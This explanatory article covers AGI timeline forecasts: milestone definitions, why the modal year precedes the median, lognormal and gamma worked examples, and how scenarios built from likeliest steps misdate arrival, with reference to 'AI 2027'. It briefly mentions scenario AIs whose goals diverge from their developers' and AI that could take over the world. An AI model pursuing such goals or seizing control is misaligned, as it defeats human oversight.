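# Year-by-year scenarios for the arrival of AGI, and the difference between the most likely year and the median year

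## What is being forecast, and what the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do almost everything people can do with their minds. Most forecasters of its arrival publish a date or a set of probabilities over dates. A few also write a story about the future. They start from the present and describe the next few months or year, then treat that description as settled and describe the period after it, continuing until the AI in the story outclasses the people who built it. The best-known such stories are Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", from 2021, and "AI 2027", which he and four co-authors published in April 2025.

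Kokotajlo used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group. His colleague and co-author Eli Lifland specialises in timelines, which are forecasts of when AI milestones will come. According to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Both men have published their probabilities alongside their stories and have revised them often, so outsiders can compare the stories with the probabilities.

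### Why "arrival" needs a named milestone

In September 2026, days after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. There is no generally accepted test for AGI. The paper compares Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests, from Alan Turing's imitation game to a set of ten varied tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

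Test scores alone do not settle whether a program is AGI. One of the tests on the list, ARC-AGI-3, puts a program into unfamiliar environments without instructions, where it must work out the goals and rules. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The organisers had already cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

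People disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes how many kinds of task a system can handle from how well it handles them. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google emphasizes breadth, so he holds that AGI arrived with language models some years ago. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term early, expects a truly intelligent system to learn better than people do from far less reading, and by that standard AGI has not arrived. The two could agree completely about what today's systems do and still give different arrival dates.

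The wording of the question can move a forecast by decades. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task, and the median answer was 2047. For the year when all human occupations would become fully automatable, the median was 2116. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites these two results as a reason not to rely on expert surveys. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do their jobs, so much of the 69-year gap probably reflects how respondents reacted to the phrasing. Two AGI dates are comparable only if the forecasters had the same event in mind.

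Kokotajlo and Lifland have for this reason mostly given up the word AGI in their technical work. They forecast a sequence of narrower milestones, which they expect in this order:

1. Automated Coder (AC): AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI for which a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
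3. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
4. Superintelligence (ASI): AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Takeoff is the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence.

The AC wording comes from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and replaces a vague question about ability with one about what a company would choose. The group's computer model uses stricter definitions. For AC, the question is whether a present-day AI project with all its human coders removed would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, using at most 5% of its computing power to run the AI. For TED-AI, the question is whether the system, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote-work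 jobs in the United States. Nobody will run either experiment, so people could still disagree about the month, and perhaps the year, in which a system meets each definition, but much less than they could about AGI. A system could meet the TED-AI definition without being able to do physical work such as mending a pipe, because the test covers only remote jobs.

The milestones are in this order because each should help bring about the next. AI research involves writing code and also what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An automated coder lets a company run experiments faster, which should help it build AI with better taste, and AI with both skills can work on its own successors. The speed of this loop is very uncertain, so a forecast for one milestone is a poor substitute for a forecast of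 another. In some of the group's simulations, only months pass between SAR and superintelligence, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more computing power. At the end of 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within a year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three.

The group's most recent figures, from November 2026, are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all think SAR will more likely than not arrive in 2027, and their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The headline "AGI in 2027" would be a fair report of their forecast for automated research but would overstate some of their views on TED-AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Someone who thought a slowdown likely could give lower probabilities for the same years without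 disagreeing about the technology.

Kokotajlo and colleagues use "AGI" to mean TED-AI unless they specify another meaning, including when they chart their own forecasts over the years. But AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) bases Kokotajlo's earliest entry, from 2018, on a public forecasting question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence, and notes that the question might resolve before TED-AI arrives.

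### Arrival dates as probabilities

Once the milestone is fixed, a forecaster can give an arrival distribution rather than a single date. The distribution assigns a probability to each year in which the milestone might come and a probability that it never does, all adding up to 100%. The numbers below are an invented example of a forecast made at the start of 2027.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
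|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 16% | 28% |
| 2029 | 13% | 41% |
| 2030 | 10% | 51% |
| 2031 | 8% | 59% |
| 2032 | 6% | 65% |
| 2033–2040 | 17% | 82% |
| 2041–2060 | 8% | 90% |
| After 2060 | 4% | 94% |
| Never | 6% | – |

The modal year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability, here 2028. It is the best guess if only an exact hit counts, but it has an 84% chance of being wrong. The chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of 2028 is only 28%.

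The median arrival date is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. The right-hand column is at 41% at the end of 2029 and 51% at the end of 2030, so the median falls late in 2030. Our imaginary forecaster can consistently say both that 2028 is the most likely year and that AGI will probably not arrive before late 2030.

Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the milestone has arrived by time *t*. The median is the earliest *t* at which *F*(*t*) reaches 0.5. The probability of "never" is 1 minus the limit of *F*(*t*) as *t* increases, and it is 6% in the last row of the table. A forecaster who puts more than 50% on "never" has no median date but can still name a modal year. Any probability of "never" above zero rules out a finite average arrival date, which is a good reason for forecasters to report medians.

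In the table, the period from 2033 to 2040 has a higher probability (17%) than 2028 (16%), but only because it covers eight years, at roughly 2% each. The mode, unlike the median, depends on how finely time is divided, so "most likely" means little until one knows whether the periods are months, years or decades.

Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape, often more so. At the end of 2025 Lifland put a 10% chance on AC arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, and the last two are more than fifty years apart. AI Futures Project gives these as all-things-considered forecasts, meaning that Lifland adjusted a model's output for what he thought the model left out. In the same document Kokotajlo put a 6% chance on AGI not having arrived by the end of 2050. That 6% covers both the possibility that AGI arrives in 2051 or later and the possibility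 that it never arrives.

One point on the curve does not determine the rest. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The AI Futures Project later converted this into a median of "maybe" 2070, which required guessing how he would have spread the other 70%. People also don't describe the curve very consistently. In the 2023 survey, some researchers gave the probability of a milestone by a given year, and others gave the year that matched a given probability. Their answers should have matched, because both questions are about the same curve, but they were very different.

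### How a scenario differs from a forecast of probabilities

A scenario is a story about how the future goes, with enough detail that a reader can picture it and dispute it. A year-by-year scenario describes each period in order, and each has to follow from the ones before it. The writer has to choose a single future, down to which company leads, what the government does, and the month in which a given system appears, whereas a probability distribution can spread belief over many futures.

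Any such path is improbable because every event in it has to happen. Its probability is the probability of the first event, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given both, and so on. Each factor is at most 1, so adding an event can lower the path's probability but never raise it. Ten events that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have about an 11% chance of all happening. If each has a 50% chance, that falls to about one in a thousand.

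Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures", and they accepted that limitation because claims about the future are so often too vague to check. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland described the aim as making the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. The team tried to follow their best guesses on large matters, such as timing, government involvement and whether the AI's goals would diverge from human ones. On smaller details, they often had to choose something specific that they did not expect. For example, the story gives its AI a particular set of goals, and Lifland recalled that the team thought those exact goals were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. They also wrote two endings, partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were.

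A scenario can fairly be criticized for misrepresenting its author's views on something important, most obviously the arrival date, but not for being unlikely to happen as written. Readers can ignore a fictional company's name, but they remember the year, which for "AI 2027" is in the title.

### The two questions

A distribution lets its author avoid choosing a year, and a story does not. Two questions follow from that.

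Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote their scenario forward from the present. Forecasters can also work backward, or backcast, by fixing an end state or a date and then working out what would have to happen before it. The order of writing adds no evidence about AI, so a perfectly consistent forecaster ought to reach the same beliefs either way, but real forecasters may not. Someone who writes forward might leave out delays that no single step makes likely, and someone who starts from a date might find reasons for it because they were looking for them.

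When the most likely year and the median differ, a story's author has to choose between them. With the invented numbers above, the choice is between 2028 and late 2030. An author who picks 2028 is using the most likely single year, but thinks there is a 72% chance that the milestone comes later or not at all. Picking the median gives roughly even odds on either side of the date, but only a 10% chance that the milestone arrives in 2030 itself. "AI 2027" used its authors' modal year, while their medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". More than a year afterwards, Lifland told AXRP that one could still debate whether the story's date stood for the median or the mode.

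## Probability theory: why the most likely year comes before the median

In the invented forecast above, the modal year is 2028 and the median falls late in 2030. Probability theory doesn't guarantee that order. If a forecast gives four successive years probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the mode is the fourth year and the median falls in the third. A forecast for completing a building with a firm deadline might well look like that. In forecasts of AGI, the mode almost always comes before the median.

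One reason is that AGI cannot arrive before today but can be delayed for decades. If someone's best guess is five years away, AGI can arrive at most five years earlier than that, but it could arrive fifty years later. Max Harms made this point about surprises in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a spring 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives Harms's own views, not the institute's. A hardware breakthrough could bring AGI forward, but by less than firm regulation or the collapse of civilization could delay it. *Forecasting AGI*, a review of prediction markets, adds that if AGI has not come by 2029, the problem may have been harder than people expected, and governments will have had more time to agree on restrictions, both of which would delay it further.

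The other reason is arithmetic, and it would apply even if the odds never got worse. AGI can arrive in 2032 only if it has not arrived in any earlier year. The yearly hazard is the chance that a milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. In the invented table, it is 18% for 2028 (16 divided by the 88 points still left) and 15% for 2032 (6 divided by 41). If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2032, our forecaster thinks it is nearly as likely to arrive that year as it was at the start of 2028 to arrive in 2028. The forecaster gives 2032 only 6% because AGI will probably have arrived before then.

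### A worked example

The lognormal distribution is a simple curve with this lean. A waiting time is lognormal if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve, so the wait is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. A single number, sigma (σ), sets how spread out the logarithms are.

Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster has a median wait of 4 years and a sigma of 0.6. The chance of a wait between 2 and 4 years is then 38%, and so is the chance of a wait between 4 and 8 years. That averages 19% a year over the first interval but only 9% a year over the second, which is twice as long. The probability per year is higher before the median, so the peak must be there.

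To find the peak exactly, write *m* for the median wait. The height of the curve at time *t* is

*f*(*t*) = 1/(*t*σ√(2π)) · exp(−(ln *t* − ln *m*)² / (2σ²)).

Taking the logarithm, differentiating with respect to ln *t* and setting the result to zero gives −1 − (ln *t* − ln *m*)/σ² = 0, so the mode is *m*·exp(−σ²). The −1 comes from the *t* in the denominator, which spreads the same probability over more calendar time as the wait gets longer. Without it the mode and the median would coincide. The mean is *m*·exp(σ²/2), later than the median because a few very long waits pull it up. For this forecaster:

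- The mode is 4·exp(−0.36), about 2.8 years, which is January 2028.
- The median is 4 years, which is April 2029.
- The mean is 4·exp(0.18), about 4.8 years, which is January 2030.

The chance that AGI has arrived by the mode is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below −σ. When σ is 0.6, this chance is 27%, whether the median wait is 4 years or 40. Our forecaster can therefore consider January 2028 the most likely moment for AGI to arrive and still think there is a 73% chance that it won't have arrived by then.

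The gap widens quickly with sigma. In every row below the median wait is 4 years.

| Sigma | Middle 80% of waits | Mode | Mean | Chance of arrival by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 to 5.9 years | 3.7 years (late 2028) | 4.2 years (mid-2029) | 38% |
| 0.6 | 1.9 to 8.6 years | 2.8 years (early 2028) | 4.8 years (early 2030) | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1.3 to 12.7 years | 1.8 years (early 2027) | 6.0 years (spring 2031) | 18% |
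| 1.2 | 0.9 to 18.6 years | 0.9 years (spring 2026) | 8.2 years (mid-2033) | 12% |

If a forecaster becomes less certain but keeps the same median, their most likely date moves earlier. Two people with the same median can have most likely dates almost three years apart just because one is more confident. An early most likely date alone is therefore weak evidence that someone expects AGI soon.

The gap also shrinks as the event gets closer. It equals *m*(1 − exp(−σ²)), which is 1.2 years for a median wait of four years and under four months for a median wait of one year. The top of the AI Futures Project's November 2026 range is a 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, which puts the median before 2028 as well.

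### Which number to report

The most likely year, the median and the mean are each the best guess under a different way of penalizing mistakes. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) covers the two standard cases: the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the mean minimizes expected squared error.

The median minimizes the average absolute error. Moving a guess one day later increases the error by a day if AGI has already arrived by the guessed date, and reduces it by a day if it hasn't. Moving later therefore helps on average until the guess reaches the median, when AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Squared error counts one miss of ten years as heavily as a hundred misses of one year, so the best guess under that measure is closer to the long tail. The mode is the best guess only when the scoring gives no credit for near misses.

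The lognormal forecaster with a sigma of 0.6 would expect these results from each guess. The last column is the square root of the average squared error.

| Guess | Chance of being within six months | Average absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, January 2028 | 20% | 2.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Median, April 2029 | 17% | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| Mean, January 2030 | 13% | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |

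The differences are small compared with the errors, though the mean does best in the last column, by about a tenth of a year. Choosing the right statistic matters less here than knowing which one a forecaster chose, because a reader who mistakes a mode for a median will misjudge the forecaster's beliefs by more than a year.

Mismatches of this kind can also make a good forecaster look bad. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily predictions of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean, while another gave the same tiny number every day. Under squared error, the knowledgeable forecaster won by 5.07 to 7.61 (lower is better). Under absolute error, the other forecaster won by 0.96 to 0.97. The knowledgeable forecaster would have won under absolute error too by reporting medians, but had not been asked for them. A forecaster who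 publishes modal years for AGI has the same problem if critics score the predictions by how many years off they were, and will tend to look too early.

Another weakness of the mode is that if dates form a continuum, no scoring rule can reliably reward people for reporting their true mode, even if every permitted probability curve is smooth and has a single peak. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) proves this using two nearly flat curves with peaks in different places. The curves can be as close to each other as one likes, so any rule must give them almost the same expected scores, but it would have to favor a different answer for each. For whole years, a rule that gives one penalty point for a wrong year and none for the right one works. For continuous dates, *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn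 and Frongillo, 2018) discusses the compromise of asking for the middle of the most likely interval of a fixed width. A scoring rule exists for that, but someone has to choose the width.

### How the width of the periods changes the mode

The choice of time periods also affects which period is most likely in an AGI forecast. The lognormal example gives 18.2% to 2027, 19.1% to 2028 and 15.6% to 2029. Moving one percentage point from 2028 to 2027 would make 2027 the most likely year without changing the median. With two-year blocks, the most likely block is 2027–28 if blocks start in odd years and 2028–29 if they start in even years. If each period is instead, for example, 10% longer than all the time before it, the most likely period lies around the median, because equal ratios of waiting time are equal steps on the logarithmic scale.

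Kokotajlo's forecast as of March 2026 is a real example. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord added up its probabilities by US presidential term. The curve peaks in 2028, during the current term, but the most likely term is the next one, at 35% compared with 28% for the current one, partly because the current term had less than three years left. The same forecast therefore gives different "most likely" answers depending on whether it is divided into years or terms.

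### If AGI may never arrive

The mean has a more basic problem, since it can't be finite if there is any chance that AGI never arrives. Koby Lewis, puzzled by people who say they have "a two-year AGI timeline", at first thought they meant the mean (*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, 2026). But the mean is infinite if "never" is treated as a date infinitely far off, and undefined if "never" is not a date at all.

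Forecasters can get around this by averaging only over the futures in which AGI arrives, which Lewis calls the conditional mean. This number is valid but easy to misread, because someone could think AGI has a 90% chance of never arriving and still report a conditional mean of two years. Lewis guesses that most people are referring to the median when they give a timeline. One reader commented that he usually thinks of the mode, which makes his timelines sound shorter.

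A chance that AGI never arrives also moves the median away from the mode. Suppose the lognormal forecaster assigns a 30% chance to "never" and scales down the rest of the curve proportionally. The mode stays at January 2028 and the mean, conditional on AGI arriving, stays at January 2030, but the median moves from April 2029 to late 2030. The chance of arrival by the mode falls from 27% to 19%.

### What the public forecasts looked like

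When "AI 2027" came out in April 2025, Harms compared it with the forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Manifold, a prediction market. Harms read both forecasts as peaking in 2027 or at its very end, with medians in 2031. If so, forecasters on both sites had roughly the same most likely year as "AI 2027" but gave AGI only even odds of arriving by some point in 2031, more than three years later.

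The Metaculus forecasts fit that description fairly well. In February 2025, the median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was April 2030. The table gives the dates by which forecasters as a group put the chance of arrival at 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Date of forecast | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
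| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| Mid-to-late 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

In every row, the wait from the median to the 75% date is at least about twice as long as the wait from the 25% date to the median. The median moved more than three years later during 2025, reaching October 2033 at one point that autumn, before returning to November 2030. The forecasters shifted their median by as much as the gap between mode and median that Harms had described.

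The lognormal is good for showing why the mode comes early, but these figures show that it cannot recover someone's mode from their quartiles. A lognormal with roughly the February 2025 quartiles would need a sigma of about 1.5, which would put its peak within about six months, in the summer of 2025. The peak Harms saw was more than two years later. Real forecasters apparently gave very little chance to AGI arriving in the next few months and spread the rest of their probability very widely.

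Harms's reading of Manifold is more doubtful. On April 8, 2025, Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year in which an AI passes a long and demanding Turing test, had the headline "2031 expected". Soon afterwards a trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029, got 62%, and asked how the median could be 2031. Another trader replied that Manifold computes the headline as a weighted average of the years. So 2031 was a mean, and the median was 2029 or earlier. The headline is easy to mistake for the median because the market's stated purpose is to find the community's median. The gap between peak and median on Manifold was probably nearer two years than four.

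That average later became a poor guide to when traders expected AGI. The last option on the market, 2049, also covers every later year and "never", so each percentage point moved there from 2029 adds 0.2 years to the headline. In March 2026 the headline was 2036. One trader who sold that spring explained that perhaps nobody would ever run the test, and that companies train their models not to pass as human. By May 2026 the headline on Manifold was 2046. If all the other options averaged 2030, the last one would have had a probability of about 84%. Yet in the same month traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, which doesn't require a Turing test, gave a 15% chance, and a few weeks earlier they had given a 29% chance of AGI before 2029.

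### One date or a range

Ord concludes that forecasters should stop summarizing their beliefs with one date. In *Broad Timelines* he again uses Kokotajlo's forecast from March 2026, which is in effect a forecast of TED-AI. Its mode was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, its median was 2030, and its middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The median wait and the 27% match the lognormal example almost exactly, but the tail is far longer. The lognormal example reaches a 90% chance of arrival after less than nine years, while Kokotajlo's forecast reaches it after about 25.

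No single year conveys that. Ord says most people would hear "4 years" as something like three to five. He also worries that the public will treat a named year as a deadline, though forecasters may think of it as a median, and will write off whoever named it if the year passes without the predicted change. He expects some of this to happen to "AI 2027". Giving a range avoids that problem and also resolves some disagreements. If one person says the world could change completely within a few years and another says it will more likely take ten or twenty, both statements are true on Ord's own distribution. His median for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of science, is 2038. His 80% range runs from 3 years to 100.

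Ord gives two arguments for believing in a wide range of years, not just reporting one. First, well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow forecast must think their equals are hardly ever right when they disagree with them. Second, most of those well-informed people have wide distributions themselves, including the ones with a reputation for short timelines. The second argument is hard to dispute. The first depends on how much people should defer to each other, and someone who has studied the evidence closely may reasonably give other opinions less weight than Ord does.

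The main objection is that the range, though wide, should not change most people's plans. Work aimed at an early arrival may do more good per hour, because fewer people are doing it, the world will be less prepared, and it is easier to plan for conditions that resemble today's. Such work may also remain more useful if AGI comes late than slow projects would if it came early. On this view, the year to plan for need not be the mode, the median or the mean. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that AGI arrives in the current presidential term. At that probability, a project that helps only if AGI arrives in that term is a better choice than one that helps only if it arrives later, provided the first would do at least 2.6 times as much good (72 divided by 28).

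Ord agrees with much of this. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he agreed that work on short timelines has special advantages and said that governments still do too little of it. He could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. But he rejects the advice that everyone should work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He would rather people specialize, with some preparing for an early arrival and others building things that take a decade.

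How much slow work belongs in that mix depends heavily on the probability of an early arrival. Ord gives the example of a book that takes five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Under the AI Futures Project's much higher probabilities, the same book would lose much more of its value, unless the world stays recognizable for some years after TED-AI arrives.

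## Probability theory: what a chain of likeliest steps adds up to

A forecaster who has an arrival distribution can find the modal year by looking for the peak. Scenario writers often get a date by repeatedly choosing the most likely next step until the story contains AGI. This date is usually neither the most likely year nor the median. It tends to be too early if the writers keep asking how long the next stage will take, and too late if they ask every year whether AGI arrives that year.

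### Adding up durations

Suppose AGI requires four consecutive stages of work with independent durations. Suppose also that each duration follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 0.5 years, which is another waiting-time curve with a long right tail. The height of the curve at *t* years is 4*t*·exp(−2*t*), which peaks at half a year. The average is one year because some stages take much longer.

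If each of the four stages takes its most likely duration of 0.5 years, AGI arrives after 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 years. But the sum of independent gamma durations with the same scale is also gamma, with a shape equal to the sum of their shapes. The total wait therefore has shape 8 and scale 0.5, so its most likely length is (8 − 1) × 0.5 = 3.5 years.

| | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 0.5 years | 0.84 years | 1.0 year |
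| One stage's figure times four | 2.0 years | 3.4 years | 4.0 years |
| The whole wait | 3.5 years | 3.8 years | 4.0 years |

The chance that all four stages finish within 2.0 years is only 5%. A stage can beat its most likely duration by at most half a year, but it can overrun by several years. Each stage has a 74% chance of overrunning, so at least one almost certainly will, and the others are unlikely to make up the time. Adding the stages' medians instead gives a much better estimate, but the date is still too early, with only a 36% chance of arrival by then. Only the mean adds exactly, so the mean time for all four stages is the sum of their individual means.

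Project planners know this problem well. *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, uses the example of building a house. People who know the work estimate a minimum, a most likely and a maximum duration for each job, such as 3, 4 and 6 days for installing drywall. The ordinary schedule, with one duration per job, ends on February 10. A computer then simulates the project thousands of times, drawing a random duration for each job and calculating the finish date. The expected finish is February 25, and the chance of finishing by February 10 is about 7%.

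Lopsided durations may not explain all fifteen days. The seven jobs whose ranges GAO lists would together take only about one day longer on average than their most likely durations. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* explains that parallel work can cause delays too. If a milestone needs two independent tests, each with a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. A third such test lowers it to 22%. An AI scenario has the same weakness if the next model needs a new data center and a new training method at the same time.

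One very uncertain step can make the total unreliable. In GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, the most likely costs of an unmanned aircraft's parts add up to $2.47 billion for 32 aircraft. That sum has about a 15% chance of being enough, and a 50% chance requires $2.61 billion. Software, which most likely costs $35.5 million per aircraft but could cost $52.5 million, accounts for about nine-tenths of the expected overrun under GAO's triangular distributions.

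The size of the error also depends on whether the stages' lengths are independent. If the four AGI stages always took equally long, perhaps because they all depended on how well one training method works, the whole wait would be four times the length of one stage. Its mode would be 2.0 years, exactly where the chain ends, while its median would be 3.4 years and the chance of arrival within 2.0 years would be 26%. The lengths of real stages are probably partly correlated, since a shortage of chips would slow them all but a stage can also have difficulties of its own. The chain would then still end too early, but by less than the independent example suggests.

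The number of steps also matters, and it is partly the writer's choice. The table below shows the same wait, with a mode of 3.5 years and a median of 3.8, divided into different numbers of equal, independent steps.

| Number of steps | Likeliest duration of each | Sum | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 40% |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 26% |
| 4 | 0.5 years | 2.0 years | 5% |
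| 8 | 0 years | 0 years | 0% |

With eight steps, each takes half a year on average, but its probability density is highest at zero. Adding the likeliest durations therefore puts AGI at the present moment, even though the total wait is unchanged. Extra steps usually make a scenario seem more careful, but here they make its date less accurate.

### Asking each year whether AGI arrives

Suppose the writer decides year by year whether AGI arrives. The chance that it arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points a year.

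| Year | Yearly hazard | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 30% | 21.6% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 40% | 20.2% | 69.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 15.1% | 84.9% |
| 6 | 60% | 9.1% | 94.0% |

The most likely year for AGI to arrive is the third, and the median falls early in the fourth. But someone who picks the likelier answer each year will write "not this year" for the first four years and face an even choice in the fifth. Arrival becomes the likelier answer only in the sixth year, and by the start of that year there is an 85% chance that AGI has already arrived.

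With a constant hazard of 20% per year, a scenario that follows the likelier outcome each year never reaches AGI, because "not this year" always has an 80% chance. Yet the modal year of arrival is the first, the median is the fourth, and the chance of arrival within ten years is 89%. Although "not this year" is likely at each step, the chance of it happening ten years in a row is only 11%.

Shorter periods make this error worse as well. In the rising-hazard example, a writer who works in two-year blocks sees a 28% chance of AGI in the first block and a 58% chance in the second, so the scenario puts AGI in year 3 or 4. A writer who works month by month never sees a chance above about 7%, even in the sixth year, when the annual chance is 60%, so the scenario runs for six years without AGI. Shorter periods move the date earlier when the writer adds up durations, but later when the writer asks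 whether AGI arrives in each period.

Most scenarios contain both kinds of judgment. A writer may decide that training the next model takes six months, and also that no war breaks out in that time. The errors can partly cancel, but the writer can't easily tell how much.

### The objection to "AI 2027"

This problem came up in October 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters write. The post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compared the scenario's first predictions with events, and a commenter described the scenario as faster than its authors' mode. Lifland replied that it had been close to most of their modes, which were mainly around 2027–2028.

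Another reader objected that the authors seemed to use "mode" in a different sense when they described their method. This reader had heard that the authors repeatedly asked what was most likely to happen next and continued from there. The reader argued that this would systematically give too early a date for a series of steps with long right tails, except perhaps if the steps were correlated in very particular ways. The four-stage example shows that the reader was right about both the error and the exception.

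Another commenter gave the example of a computer-generated picture in which each pixel has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most likely picture is entirely black, but nearly every picture the computer makes will be about 49% white. With 100 pixels, the all-black picture is about seven times as likely as any particular picture with 49 white pixels, but there are roughly 10²⁹ pictures with 49 white pixels. Similarly, a scenario in which nothing surprising happens can be more likely than any other single scenario and still look nothing like what will happen.

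The thread also compared the scenario method with the way a language model can write text. Such a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and greedy search always takes the most likely token. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives an example in which the greedy choices have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, so the whole sequence has a probability of 0.048. Another sequence has a less likely second token but is more probable overall, because the tokens after it are together more likely.

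The same thing can happen in a story about AI policy. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a government stays out of AI development, with three equally likely outcomes afterward, and a 40% chance that it steps in, after which one outcome has a 90% chance. A writer who chooses the most likely option at each step keeps the government out and gets a story with a 20% chance, even though the most likely story in which the government steps in has a 36% chance.

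Finding the most likely complete story would not solve the problem, though, as the black picture shows. In machine translation, according to *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020), the single most likely translation under a model is in many cases an empty one. Yet the model rarely produces an empty translation if it draws words at random according to their probabilities. A sentence has many acceptable translations, and they divide the probability among them.

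Lifland replied that by "mode" he had meant only the most likely year for a superhuman coder, judged from the scenario's starting point. He thought the mode was not well defined for most other choices in the story, because it depends on how the writer divides up the possibilities and which earlier events the writer takes as given. One of his examples is an AI's goals. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they match what its developers want and a 70% chance that they don't, with that 70% split evenly among seven kinds of unwanted goal. The wanted goals are then three times as likely as any single alternative, but a writer who first asks only whether the goals match will find that a mismatch is more likely.

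He said the team chose what intuitively felt most likely at each point, mostly without calculating it, while also trying to keep the whole story plausible, with enough surprises. By that account, the objection is correct about chains of likeliest steps but applies only partly to "AI 2027", which had a separate forecast for the year. It applies fully to any reader who takes the plausibility of each step as evidence for the final date.

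### Why a smooth story can be too fast

In the 2026 AXRP interview, Lifland gave a simple example of a surprise that a step-by-step story leaves out. If an extreme event has a 3% chance each month, the most likely outcome every month is that it doesn't happen. But the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, it is 63%. Lifland thought the team had probably not corrected for this enough, and said, "Maybe we should have sampled more crazy things happening."

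His example doesn't show whether the missing event would bring AGI forward or delay it. In the MIRI essay, Harms argued that the missing events would mostly cause delay. Harms understood the method of "AI 2027" as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, and thought it led to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Such a plan leaves no room for things to go wrong, and something usually does. The possible shocks Harms listed included tariffs on AI chips, a war over Taiwan, a major terrorist attack and the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal.

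The argument holds only if setbacks add more time than breakthroughs save. Suppose a smooth plan takes 24 months, and each month there is a 3% chance of a setback that adds a year and a 3% chance of a breakthrough that saves four months. Over 24 months, setbacks add 8.6 months on average and breakthroughs save 2.9, so the expected delay is nearly six months. If breakthroughs also saved a year, the average delay would be zero, but the smooth plan would still leave out events that will probably happen.

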